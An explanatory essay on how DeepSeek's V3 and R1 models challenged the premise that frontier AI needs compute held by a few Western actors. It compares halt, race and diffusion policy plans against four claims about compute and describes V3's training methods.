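# DeepSeek and the assumption that frontier AI needs compute only a few Western actors hold

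## The assumption about compute and the plans that rest on it

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company. Between May 2024 and January 2025 it published a series of language models close in quality to the best American ones and, by its own account, far cheaper to train. The models drew attention well outside computing because many people who write about the future of AI had thought this could not happen, or not so soon. They assumed that the strongest systems needed enormous numbers of specialised chips, and that the few Western companies and states holding those chips could therefore control the technology, whether to stop AI development or to win a race. This assumption, the *compute-concentration premise*, appears in plans that otherwise have little in common.

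### What compute is and what it buys

"Compute" is short for computing power. To train a language model, developers run text through a network of numbers, called parameters or weights, and adjust them until the network predicts the text better. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's *training compute*, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. People who rent or run the chips more often count GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most of this work, running for one hour. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at full speed, but chips do less in real training runs because they spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

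The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the compute used to train V3, the model on which DeepSeek later built R1. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market. Each trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on that cluster. DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or a little under two months. Two further stages brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

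Nearly all of those hours went into *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. *Reinforcement learning* comes afterwards. *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, an essay in the Second Thoughts newsletter from the weeks after R1, explains that developers give the model many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, and reinforce whatever behaviour led to correct answers. For V3, all the training after pretraining and context extension took 5,000 GPU-hours, under 0.2 per cent of the total. That share has since grown across the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from using more compute when a model answers a question, and less from model size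 alone.

Developers spend so much because of *scaling laws*, the measured pattern that a model's prediction error falls smoothly, along a power law, as compute, data and model size grow together. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that ten times the compute always cuts the error by 11 per cent. If a $1 million run ends with an error of 3.00, a $10 million run ends at 2.67, a $100 million run at 2.38 and a $1 billion run at 2.11. The biggest spender always has the lowest error, and each step costs ten times the last, so fewer and fewer organisations can afford it. But the curve holds only for a given algorithm. If someone finds a method that makes each operation as useful as ten of the old ones, a $10 million run ends at 2.38, as a $100 million run did before.

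Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) caution in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that scaling laws predict error on the training objective, and that performance on a particular task can jump or stall in ways the smooth curve does not show. Developers have still bet on the curve. The compute used for notable systems doubled about every six months and grew about 350 million times over 13 years. The number of operations chips gave per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so the rest of the growth came from higher spending.

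A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it and train it further. Users do not need the compute that went into the original training. The developer cannot take the model back, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than they could if it stayed on the developer's servers.

### DeepSeek's releases and the market's reaction

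Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded, owns the company and funded its work, and Liang had been buying thousands of Nvidia chips since 2021. DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 and, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, started a price war among Chinese AI companies. V3 followed in December 2024, with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are used for any one token. DeepSeek then gave V3 further training in step-by-step reasoning to make R1, which it released on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use the weights commercially. DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance "on par with OpenAI-o1", the reasoning model OpenAI had announced the previous September. Second Thoughts reported a consensus among early users that R1 was mostly less capable than o1, but better than nearly everything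 else on many tasks and available at about a thirtieth of o1's price.

A week later, on Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent. The Edge Singapore, carrying a Bloomberg report, put the loss at $589 billion, the largest one-day fall in value for any company in US stock market history. The previous record, about $279 billion, was also Nvidia's. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reports that the Nasdaq index closed down 3.1 per cent, the chipmaker Broadcom 17 per cent and Oracle 14 per cent. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reports that by mid-afternoon the power company Constellation had fallen 20 per cent and its competitor Vistra more than a quarter.

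Investors also sold shares in power companies because they expected the industry to want less compute overall. If they had only feared that Nvidia would lose customers to another chipmaker, they would have had no reason to sell these shares, since every chip needs electricity. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor disagreed and wrote the same day that the industry would end up "wanting more compute, not less". Mok records that Nvidia's shares rose about 9 per cent on the Tuesday, recovering a little under half of their fall.

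The market had barely moved when DeepSeek published its $5.576 million figure a month before the sell-off. DeepSeek's fame is what changed over the weekend, when its app passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The sell-off is good evidence of what investors had believed about compute, but not of whether they had been right.

### Halt, race and diffusion plans

Investors had a stake in this assumption, and so did several groups that had based proposals for the arrival of very capable AI partly on it. Most of these proposals fall into three kinds.

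A *halt plan* aims to stop or cap the development of more capable AI, usually through a treaty and limits on compute. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose staff think the present course probably ends in human extinction. Barnett and Scher want states to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use it for a moratorium that might last decades.

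In a *race plan*, the United States and its allies reach advanced AI first and use their lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed the best-known version. Barnett and Scher draw on him and on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a scenario they call the US National Project. In this scenario, the US government would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep the technology from terrorists, and turn its lead in AI into a decisive advantage over everyone else.

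People who favour a *diffusion plan* expect capability to spread widely, or want it to, and rely on openness, adoption, defence and adaptation to keep the result tolerable. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in 2023, meaning heavy investment in technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about it because biological weapons seem to them much easier to build than to defend against. They are a party to the dispute and admit that they may have misrepresented other people's positions. Their document appeared four months after R1, so it is better evidence of the kinds of plan people propose than of what anyone assumed before R1.

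Some proposals fit none of the three. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, for example, have described a world in which states slow one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. That idea depends on compute as much as a halt does, because a state can only threaten a project it can detect. Barnett and Scher judge that projects are visible for now because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they add that this could change.

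Writers on AI policy use the word "diffusion" in three ways. It can mean the spread of a capability to more developers, as when Sastry and colleagues observe that the first groups to replicate GPT-3 either had a lot of compute or had large grants from someone who did. It can also mean adoption, the uptake of AI by firms and households across an economy, as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes how unevenly AI systems have spread between countries. Adoption can be high in a country that trains no frontier models. Finally, the word appears in the name of the AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule of January 2025 that limited exports of advanced chips to control where the compute for frontier models could go. The next administration dropped the rule that May.

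### Four claims inside one premise

The assumption that frontier AI needs compute only a few Western actors hold contains at least four claims, and news that disproves one may not affect the others. People tend to treat it as a single belief that is either true or false. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a strong version of this view, stating that R1 left the assumption "rendered invalid within a single news cycle". It also makes a smaller error by attributing to R1 a training cost of under $6 million, a figure DeepSeek had published for V3.

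The *scale claim* is that whoever uses the most compute reaches new levels of capability first. It is a forecast based on the scaling laws. Before R1, there was serious talk of companies spending $100 billion on a single training run by 2027. The claim applies to general-purpose systems at the frontier, and Sastry and colleagues note that specialised systems have done impressive things with much less compute.

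The *follower claim* is that actors with much less compute cannot get close to the frontier soon after it advances. This claim needs extra support because followers know which methods worked and can skip the dead ends. An unnamed participant in a closed-door session of Chinese investors and researchers, quoted by Second Thoughts, estimated that this reduces the compute needed by a factor of ten.

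The *holder claim* is that a few Western companies and states hold the compute that frontier AI needs. Very few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication needs, and the most important fabricator, TSMC, is in Taiwan. But a company did not have to make chips to own them, and a Chinese hedge fund had bought thousands.

The last claim, the *control claim*, is that the concentration is durable and visible enough for governments to act on. Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for it. Large clusters of AI chips draw up to dozens of megawatts and fill buildings the size of football fields, so outsiders can find them. A chip's owner can keep others from using it, which nobody can reliably do with a published algorithm. Officials can count chips, and few firms supply them. The same paper lists weak points, including algorithmic progress, data centres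 hidden underground or inside other industrial sites, and the difficulty of telling what a building's computers are doing even after it has been found.

OpenAI announced o1 in mid-September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched or nearly matched it about four months later with a fraction of the resources. This is evidence against the follower claim. It doesn't weaken the scale claim, because OpenAI had more compute, got there first, and had already shown a stronger successor, o3. The follower claim may still hold for later models, since reasoning models were new, the runs behind them were still small, and a technique takes the fewest resources to copy at that stage.

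A few Western actors could hold most of the world's compute and still be unable to control who develops dangerous AI. For example, American firms might go on owning most advanced chips, but better algorithms could cut the compute needed for some dangerous capability to a few hundred chips, so that owning most of them would no longer help control it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) raises the concern that states may be unable to monitor all the compute that matters if dangerous capabilities take less of it.

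A single claim can also hold for some uses of AI and fail for others. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes uses in which more performance is always worth having from those in which a fixed level is enough. When users need to outperform an opponent, as they might in a contest between attackers and defenders of computer networks, whoever can keep paying for more compute stays ahead, and export controls can sustain a lasting gap. When a fixed level is enough, cheaper training eventually lets everyone reach it, and the controls only delay this.

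The four claims are not fully independent, because if the scale claim fails, most of the others fail too. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes such a case, in which pretraining reaches a ceiling and nothing else raises general capability much beyond it. The cost of reaching the ceiling then falls as chips and methods improve, more companies reach it, and an industry of a few firms becomes one of many. Failures of the other claims do not undermine the scale claim as easily, since followers can become very quick while the leaders stay ahead.

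### Why agreement between rivals proves little here

People who want to stop AI and people who want to win at it both treat compute as scarce and concentrated. Their agreement corroborates that premise only if they reached it independently. Suppose three authors investigate separately, and each gets such questions right 80 per cent of the time. A reader who starts at even odds and learns that all three concluded the premise was true should multiply the odds by four three times, which gives about 98 per cent confidence. If all three instead took the premise from the same few papers and chip statistics, there was only one investigation, so the reader should multiply the odds by four once and be 80 per cent confident.

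The real case looks more like the second, since both camps had the same scaling results and the same facts about the chip industry. Both also had reason to hope the premise was true, because a halt can be enforced, or a race won, only if somebody can keep control of the compute. Neither camp therefore had much incentive to attack it. Agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from someone whose plan would be easier if the premise were false. On the halt side, Barnett and Scher do list the viability of compute governance among their open research questions, so they treat at least part of the premise as unproven.

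Plans that share a premise also fail together if it is wrong. If three plans rest on one premise that has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, there is a one-in-five chance that all three are mistaken, and a policymaker gains no safety by switching between them. If each plan instead rested on its own independent premise with the same chance of being wrong, all three would be mistaken less than 1% of the time.

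If followers can catch up quickly and cheaply, the damage differs by plan. A treaty has to cover far more actors and far smaller clusters, while a race plan loses the months of lead in which its government was supposed to do something decisive. Diffusion plans are right that capability spreads, but if defence and adaptation take time, they also depend on some interval between the first laboratory to build a dangerous capability and the hundredth, which cheap imitation shortens.

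## What halt, race and diffusion plans said about compute before R1

The plans below were all published before DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so they could not take it into account. An author can assert each of the four claims, deny it, not mention it, or rely on it without saying so. A plan relies on a claim if the plan would fail when the claim is false. For example, a legal cap on training compute relies on the scale claim, because the cap does little if developers can reach dangerous capabilities without much compute.

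### The case for governing AI through compute

In February 2024, Girish Sastry and eighteen other researchers published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which makes the most complete case for the premise. Five of the nineteen worked at OpenAI, and others came from universities and from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. Sastry and colleagues think chips are easier to control than algorithms, and they give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm.

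Much of the plans' evidence that compute is concentrated consists of market shares. Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres. TSMC made about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips that factories produced for outside customers in 2020, and Samsung made the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. These figures support the claim that only a few Western actors hold the compute frontier AI needs only if the makers, or their governments, can choose the customers and keep the chips from being resold.

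The paper suits people with opposed aims because it lists uses for compute policy without its authors agreeing on which they want. A government could use compute policy to change the pace of AI progress, which halt plans need. It could also pool compute in one joint megaproject, as some race plans propose, or redistribute AI development across countries, which some advocates of diffusion would welcome.

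Sastry and colleagues make all four claims, with caveats. They admit that their focus on deep learning, the most compute-hungry branch of AI, biases them towards finding compute important. They warn that regulators would have to move any threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, citing a 2023 paper that predicted how efficiency gains would spread capabilities. They also advise governments to leave small-scale compute alone, which is sensible only if small clusters can't do anything very dangerous.

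People were already disputing the control claim in print sixteen months before R1. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, published in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, that US export controls were clearly failing. Sastry and colleagues cite them for serious doubts about whether the controls were well aimed and well enforced.

### Race plans

Aschenbrenner set out his race plan in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he criticises people who think export controls have taken China out of the race. He thinks China could catch up by building larger clusters than the United States and stealing the algorithms.

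Chipmaking generations are labelled in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. Chinese factories had reached 7 nm, the generation of Nvidia's A100. Aschenbrenner thinks 7 nm is enough, because most of the gains in AI chips have come from better design. He estimates that Huawei's 910B, a Chinese chip that performs about as well as an A100, cost $17,000. An Nvidia H100 had about three times the performance and cost $20,000 to $25,000, so China paid roughly two to three times as much for the same performance.

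Aschenbrenner also argues that chips that cost more to make would not add much to the cost of a data centre. He estimates that manufacturing accounts for less than 20 per cent of what Nvidia charges, and chips for 50 to 60 per cent of what a data centre costs. At the top of those ranges, tripling the manufacturing cost adds 40 per cent to the price of the chips and 24 per cent to the cost of the data centre, if the seller's profit per chip stays the same. He thinks China could bear even a tenfold increase without much trouble, but on the same figures that would roughly double the cost of the data centre. His argument is weaker on quantity. He says it is a critical open question how many 7 nm chips China could make, and he notes that Chinese chips still used Western memory.

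He expects electricity to limit the largest clusters before chips do. China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, so he finds it quite plausible that China would build the biggest clusters.

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks America's advantage is better algorithms. In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he estimates that algorithmic progress makes training about half an order of magnitude (roughly 3.2 times) more efficient each year. A laboratory two years ahead can therefore do with one chip what its rival does with ten, and a four-year lead makes that a hundred. He guesses that export controls raise Chinese costs by a factor of perhaps three, so he considers algorithmic secrets much more important than the controls. He also believes that American laboratories guard these secrets so badly that China will steal them.

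Aschenbrenner therefore denies the holder claim and mostly denies the control claim, but he makes a version of the follower claim. He expected the leading American laboratories to pull far ahead of everyone else, including the makers of open models, because they had stopped publishing their methods. Seven months later DeepSeek gave away a model close to OpenAI's best public one. His forecast covered the next couple of years, so R1 didn't refute it outright, but it was early evidence against it. He allows for a Chinese company catching up by theft but does not discuss one that catches up and then publishes its methods.

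Amodei's plan depends much more on chips. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. Amodei wants the democracies to secure and keep nearly all the compute that matters, but he does not say that they already hold it or that they will keep it. He says that even a temporary advantage would be enough, so the plan doesn't need the chips to stay out of China forever.

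One Chinese company near the frontier is enough to refute the claim that only Western companies have enough compute to get there. It is harder to refute the proposal to create that concentration by restricting chips, because a Chinese success might mean that the restrictions can't work, or that they came too late or had too many gaps. Advocates of restrictions should therefore say what would change their minds. Amodei's essay mentions delay but doesn't say how long a delay would be worth having.

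On 13 January 2025, a week before R1, the US government published the AI Diffusion Framework, which made it official policy to concentrate AI compute in the United States and its closest allies. The framework gave eighteen countries unrestricted access to American chips, kept an effective ban on sales to China, and capped sales to most other countries. *Silent Saboteurs*, a February 2025 paper by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, adds that American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. Officials would not have needed these limits if they had thought compute would stay concentrated without them.

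### Halt plans

In November 2023, Andrea Miotti and a collaborator drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, whose main provision bans developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. The draft sets a moratorium threshold of 10^24 FLOP and a lower "danger threshold" of 10^21. PauseAI, a campaign group, set its own threshold at 10^25, and a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of models above 10^26.

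According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the pretraining run took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Miotti's treaty would have banned the run. PauseAI's compute limit would have allowed it, and the American notification threshold was about thirty times the run's compute.

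A government would also have had to find the cluster. Sastry and colleagues illustrate how visible AI supercomputers are with a cluster of 20,000 H100s that draws more than 25 megawatts. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would need only about 2.6 megawatts, a load much easier to hide inside an ordinary data centre or factory. The danger threshold would be even harder to police, because a single chip doing 10^15 operations a second would pass 10^21 operations in less than twelve days. A treaty with a threshold that low could not rely on inspectors spotting a few enormous buildings.

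ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti heads, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The plan's first phase is meant to stop anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for twenty years. The second builds international institutions strong enough to survive geopolitical rivalry and rogue projects, and the third develops AI that humans can control. The blogger starship006 (2024) summarises the conditions for the first phase: no AIs improving AIs, no AIs able to break out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps systems below superhuman level. He thought these conditions would be costly to meet and unpopular.

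Compute is a natural way to measure only the last of these conditions, since the others restrict what a system does or how people use it. If capability came to need far less compute, all four conditions would still make sense as aims, but governments would find it harder to enforce them because they would have to look inside many more organisations. Twenty years is a long time for the control claim to hold. At Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, twenty years of algorithmic progress would cut the compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor of ten billion. That rate is unlikely to last that long, but even a small fraction of it would undermine a fixed threshold.

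PauseAI (2024) comes closest to saying this itself. The 9 October 2024 version of its proposal asks for an international agency and a ban on training general systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless someone can guarantee their safety. It defines these as systems that have more than 10^12 parameters, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or are expected by their developers to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. V3, with 671 billion parameters, falls below both numerical limits. Only the third test could have covered it, and that test requires a regulator to judge a model's abilities before training begins.

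PauseAI says that the chip supply chain is centralised enough for global oversight, but that this won't last because training costs are falling exponentially. It expects that one day a potentially superintelligent model might cost a few thousand dollars to train, perhaps on consumer hardware. It therefore suggests limits on progress in chip design and lithography, and limits on publishing training algorithms, enforced like bans on illegal pornography. It cites the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, as a publication that changed what was possible. DeepSeek's papers on V3 and R1, which set out cheaper methods for anyone to copy, are the kind of publication it wanted to restrict.

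### Diffusion plans

Two of the three best-known arguments for diffusion, the spread of AI capability, depend at some point on concentrated compute.

On 5 January 2025, two weeks before R1, Buterin published *d/acc: one year later*, a follow-up to *My techno-optimism*, the essay in which he had proposed defensive acceleration. There he discusses what to do if liability rules prove too weak. One option is to build the capacity to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment, to give defenders time to prepare. He suggests that industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, could carry a component that lets them run only if several international bodies sign off every week.

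Buterin's plan is a halt held in reserve, and it relies on the control claim as heavily as Miotti's treaty does. It also relies on the follower claim, because exempting consumer chips is safe only if nobody can get far with them. At Aschenbrenner's rate of algorithmic progress, developers would need two years to make up for a 90 per cent cut in compute and four years for a 99 per cent cut. They would probably take longer, since researchers also need chips to test new algorithms. The cut might therefore provide roughly the time Buterin wants, but not much more.

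Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models in his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies can steal the model files, and would mostly handicap the United States and its allies. He also addressed the worry that criminals would use open models, writing that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater compute to keep bad actors in check. His plan therefore depends on compute staying concentrated, and on someone paying to train models near the frontier and then giving them away, as Meta was then doing.

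The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain lasting power from a general technology more by spreading it through their economies than by inventing it first. He draws on past industrial revolutions and emphasises how many engineers a country trains to put a technology to use. His argument does not depend on any of the four claims. A Chinese company could match the American frontier, or fall ten years behind it, without showing that Ding was right or wrong.

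### The plans against the four claims

The table gives each plan a mark on each claim, with a phrase from the text or a short reason. Sastry and colleagues appear first for comparison. Miotti's treaty and *A Narrow Path* share a row because both come from Miotti.

| Text | Scale claim | Follower claim | Holder claim | Control claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Asserts: "general performance predictably improves as more compute is applied" | Asserts: compute was "the key factor" in who could build large language models | Asserts: "an extremely concentrated supply chain" | Asserts: "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" |
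| Race: Situational Awareness | Asserts, with a limit: "scaling compute is only part of the story" | Asserts, if secrets stay secret: "I expect Western labs to be well ahead" | Denies: "7nm is enough!" | Denies: China may "simply outbuild the US" |
| Race: Amodei | Relies on: the coalition gains its lead by "scaling quickly" | Relies on: "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" | Relies on: the coalition has a supply chain worth securing | Relies on: "blocking or delaying adversaries' access" |
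| Halt: *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* and *A Narrow Path* | Relies on: a limit on compute stands in for a limit on capability | Relies on: small developers must stay far behind for the ban to hold | Silent: the cap would bind every signatory | Relies on: the ban has to hold for "the next 20 years" |
| Halt: PauseAI | Relies on: it defines dangerous systems partly by FLOP | Denies in the long run: "a few thousand dollars or less" | Asserts: the US is "home to virtually all leading AI companies" | Asserts for now: centralisation "enables global oversight" |
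| Diffusion: Buterin | Relies on: a cut in compute has to slow progress | Relies on: he exempts consumer chips | Silent | Relies on: chips would need weekly permission to run |
| Diffusion: Zuckerberg | Relies on: a rich company has to train the models it gives away | Denies: rivals will get the models anyway | Relies on: large institutions have more compute than attackers | Silent |
| Diffusion: Ding | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

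Some of these marks are debatable, especially Zuckerberg's on the follower claim. He mainly has theft in mind, and stealing a model doesn't show that a country could train one with less compute. PauseAI could also count as asserting the follower claim in 2024, since it notes that the high cost of training made enforcement easier at the time.

### Where the compute claims came from

The plans' evidence for the scale claim came mostly from the same research. Sastry and colleagues reproduce a scaling-law chart from a 2020 paper and cite a 2018 analysis of how quickly training compute was growing. Amodei co-wrote both while at OpenAI, where Aschenbrenner also later worked. Amodei's proposal that democracies should scale quickly therefore rests on some of the same measurements as Sastry and colleagues' statement that performance improves predictably with scale. This overlap doesn't make the scaling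 results wrong, and other groups have since repeated the measurements, but the agreement between these plans adds little evidence beyond them.

When Amodei proposes blocking access to chips, he does not estimate how well it would work. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes a race to superintelligence, notes that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also calls this strategy the "entente". That suggests the idea was circulating among people who already knew one another's work.

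PauseAI's proposed checks closely resemble those Sastry and colleagues discuss. Both include tracking chips and having chips or their owners report how the chips are used. One group may have borrowed from the other, or each may have independently found the obvious ways to monitor large computers.

Several of the plans also use nuclear comparisons. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium in an appendix, PauseAI wants a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, Amodei mentions the Atoms for Peace programme, and Aschenbrenner wants a nonproliferation regime that the leading power enforces. The comparison supports the control claim because uranium, like chips, is physical and inspectors can count it. It fails on the follower claim because physics largely sets how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve.

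Aschenbrenner was the one author who did his own calculations on Chinese chips, and he rejected the claim that only a few Western actors hold the compute frontier AI needs. His numbers are rough, and his conclusion isn't neutral either, because he wanted readers to be alarmed about China. But it deserves some weight, because he looked at the costs and decided against a view that a race advocate would have found convenient, that America could win by withholding chips.

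### Two reviews after R1

Rhodium Group reviewed American policy rather than the plans of campaigners and company founders, and listed five assumptions behind it. Policymakers assumed that chip controls would hold back China's own chip production and widen the American lead, and that the controls could confine Chinese AI companies to their home market. They also assumed that the United States could make other countries' access to compute conditional on their cooperation, that it could stop rivals from free-riding on expensive American models, and that demand for electricity would grow exponentially along with AI.

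The assumptions about chip production and conditional access are forms of the holder and control claims. The assumption about free-riding is close to the follower claim, and R1 challenged it most. The assumption that Chinese companies can be confined to their home market doesn't follow from any of the four claims, because a country can lack the compute to lead and still win customers abroad by giving away good models. Rhodium thinks this was R1's main effect and calls R1 an accelerant for open models. It rejects the idea that DeepSeek had shown large amounts of compute to be unnecessary, since developers elsewhere would use the same methods to build bigger models.

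Rhodium also finds a gap in the control claim that is unrelated to DeepSeek. The United States had ordered American engineers to stop servicing advanced chipmaking tools in Chinese factories. Japan and the Netherlands refused to apply the same rule to equipment already installed there, so their companies kept helping those factories. American officials expected the controls to have more effect as Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips spread through data centres outside China. This makes the control claim testable, because if it is right, Chinese developers should fall further behind as Blackwell clusters come into use.

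Online communities worried about AI risk also argued after R1 about whether they had misjudged China. One side complained that the communities had not foreseen that Chinese companies would advance the state of the art in open models, or that techniques such as distillation would spread capability between countries. Someone on the other side answered that DeepSeek seemed to be building on the work of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He largely conceded after his opponent said that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent now led on many mathematics and coding tests. Another participant objected that treating China as the danger was a self-fulfilling prophecy.

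The texts support a narrower version of the complaint. PauseAI had written that training would become cheap, and Aschenbrenner had described in detail how China could compete. But PauseAI didn't say when training would become cheap, and Aschenbrenner thought China would need a large national effort and stolen secrets. None of the plans discusses a hedge fund in Hangzhou that publishes its methods.

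### How widely the plans shared each claim

The scale claim had the broadest support. All seven plans in the table except Ding's assert it or rely on it. Aschenbrenner says the most about its limits but still attributes as much as half of AI progress to more compute.

Four of the seven, Amodei, Miotti, PauseAI and Buterin, rely on the control claim or assert it, though they want to use that control in very different ways. Only Aschenbrenner denies the claim, and he and PauseAI both expect it to become less true over time. Amodei, Miotti, Buterin and Aschenbrenner support the follower claim, while PauseAI and Zuckerberg disagree with it.

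Newspapers most often associated DeepSeek's success with the holder claim, that the compute is in Western hands, but this is the least common of the claims. Only PauseAI, Amodei and Zuckerberg assert it or rely on it. A halt by treaty requires the holders to be few and willing to sign, but they don't have to be Western, and China could be one of them.

Of the seven texts, only Amodei's plan depends on all four claims, and he proposed to make the holder and control claims true by restricting chips. Seven texts are a small sample, and the choice of texts affects the count.

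## How DeepSeek-V3 and R1 were trained, and what the $5.6 million figure counts

DeepSeek published its methods in two papers, in enough detail for outsiders to see where the savings came from and check some of the numbers. Most of the savings came with V3. R1 is V3 after a short second round of training.

### Using a small part of a large model

V3 is a Transformer with 61 layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses every parameter to process every token.

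A *mixture of experts* replaces a layer's feed-forward network with many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. V3 does this in 58 of its layers. Each has 256 experts, of which the router picks eight, plus one shared expert that handles every token. Given the dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each expert has about 44 million parameters. The experts hold about 656 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, but a token passes through only nine experts in each of these layers, or about 23 billion parameters. The other 14 or 15 billion, mostly in attention, work on every token, so each token uses about 37 billion parameters, or about an eighteenth of the model.

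If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven routing to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects only whether the router picks it. After every training step, the method lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. When DeepSeek tried this on a model with 229 billion parameters, the score on a set of programming problems rose from 40.2 to 46.3 per cent, but the score on a general knowledge test fell by about a point.

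Tokens also have to travel between chips, because DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Communication took about as long as calculation, so a chip that did one after the other would have spent about half its time waiting. The problem was worse on the H800 because Nvidia had given it slower links between chips than the H100. DeepSeek wrote a scheduler, DualPipe, that moves data for one piece of work while the chip calculates another. DeepSeek also sent each token to at most four servers and set aside 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units to manage the traffic.

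### Smaller memories and shorter numbers

*Multi-head latent attention* mainly saves memory. When a model writes text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. V3 has 128 attention heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, so standard attention would store 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 instead stores a compressed vector of 512 numbers and a 64-number key that carries the token's position, 576 in all, or 57 times fewer. At two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens would need about 9 gigabytes across V3's 61 layers, compared with about 512 gigabytes under standard attention.

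DeepSeek's advantage over its rivals was smaller than that, because they had been cutting this memory too. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) notes that Meta's Llama models had moved to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. Stored keys and values matter mainly when a model generates text. Pretraining uses existing text, so DeepSeek's method probably did little to lower the $5.6 million. It did make V3 cheaper to run, and it must have helped with R1, whose training required the model to generate millions of answers.

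DeepSeek also saved compute by using numbers with fewer bits, which makes arithmetic faster but less exact. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic, and DeepSeek did most of it for V3 with 8-bit numbers, in theory doubling the speed of the usual 16-bit training. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of sizes. If the software scales a whole matrix so that its largest entry fits, one unusually large value pushes many of the small ones towards zero. DeepSeek instead scaled numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the data passing through the network, so that an outlier affected only its own group.

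The H800 also rounds its running totals when it adds up 8-bit products. In a test on random matrices, DeepSeek found that this caused errors of up to nearly 2 per cent, so it moved the partial sums into 32-bit registers after every 128 elements. It kept higher precision for sensitive parts such as attention and the router. In trial models trained on about a trillion tokens, the prediction error stayed within 0.25 per cent of a 16-bit run's.

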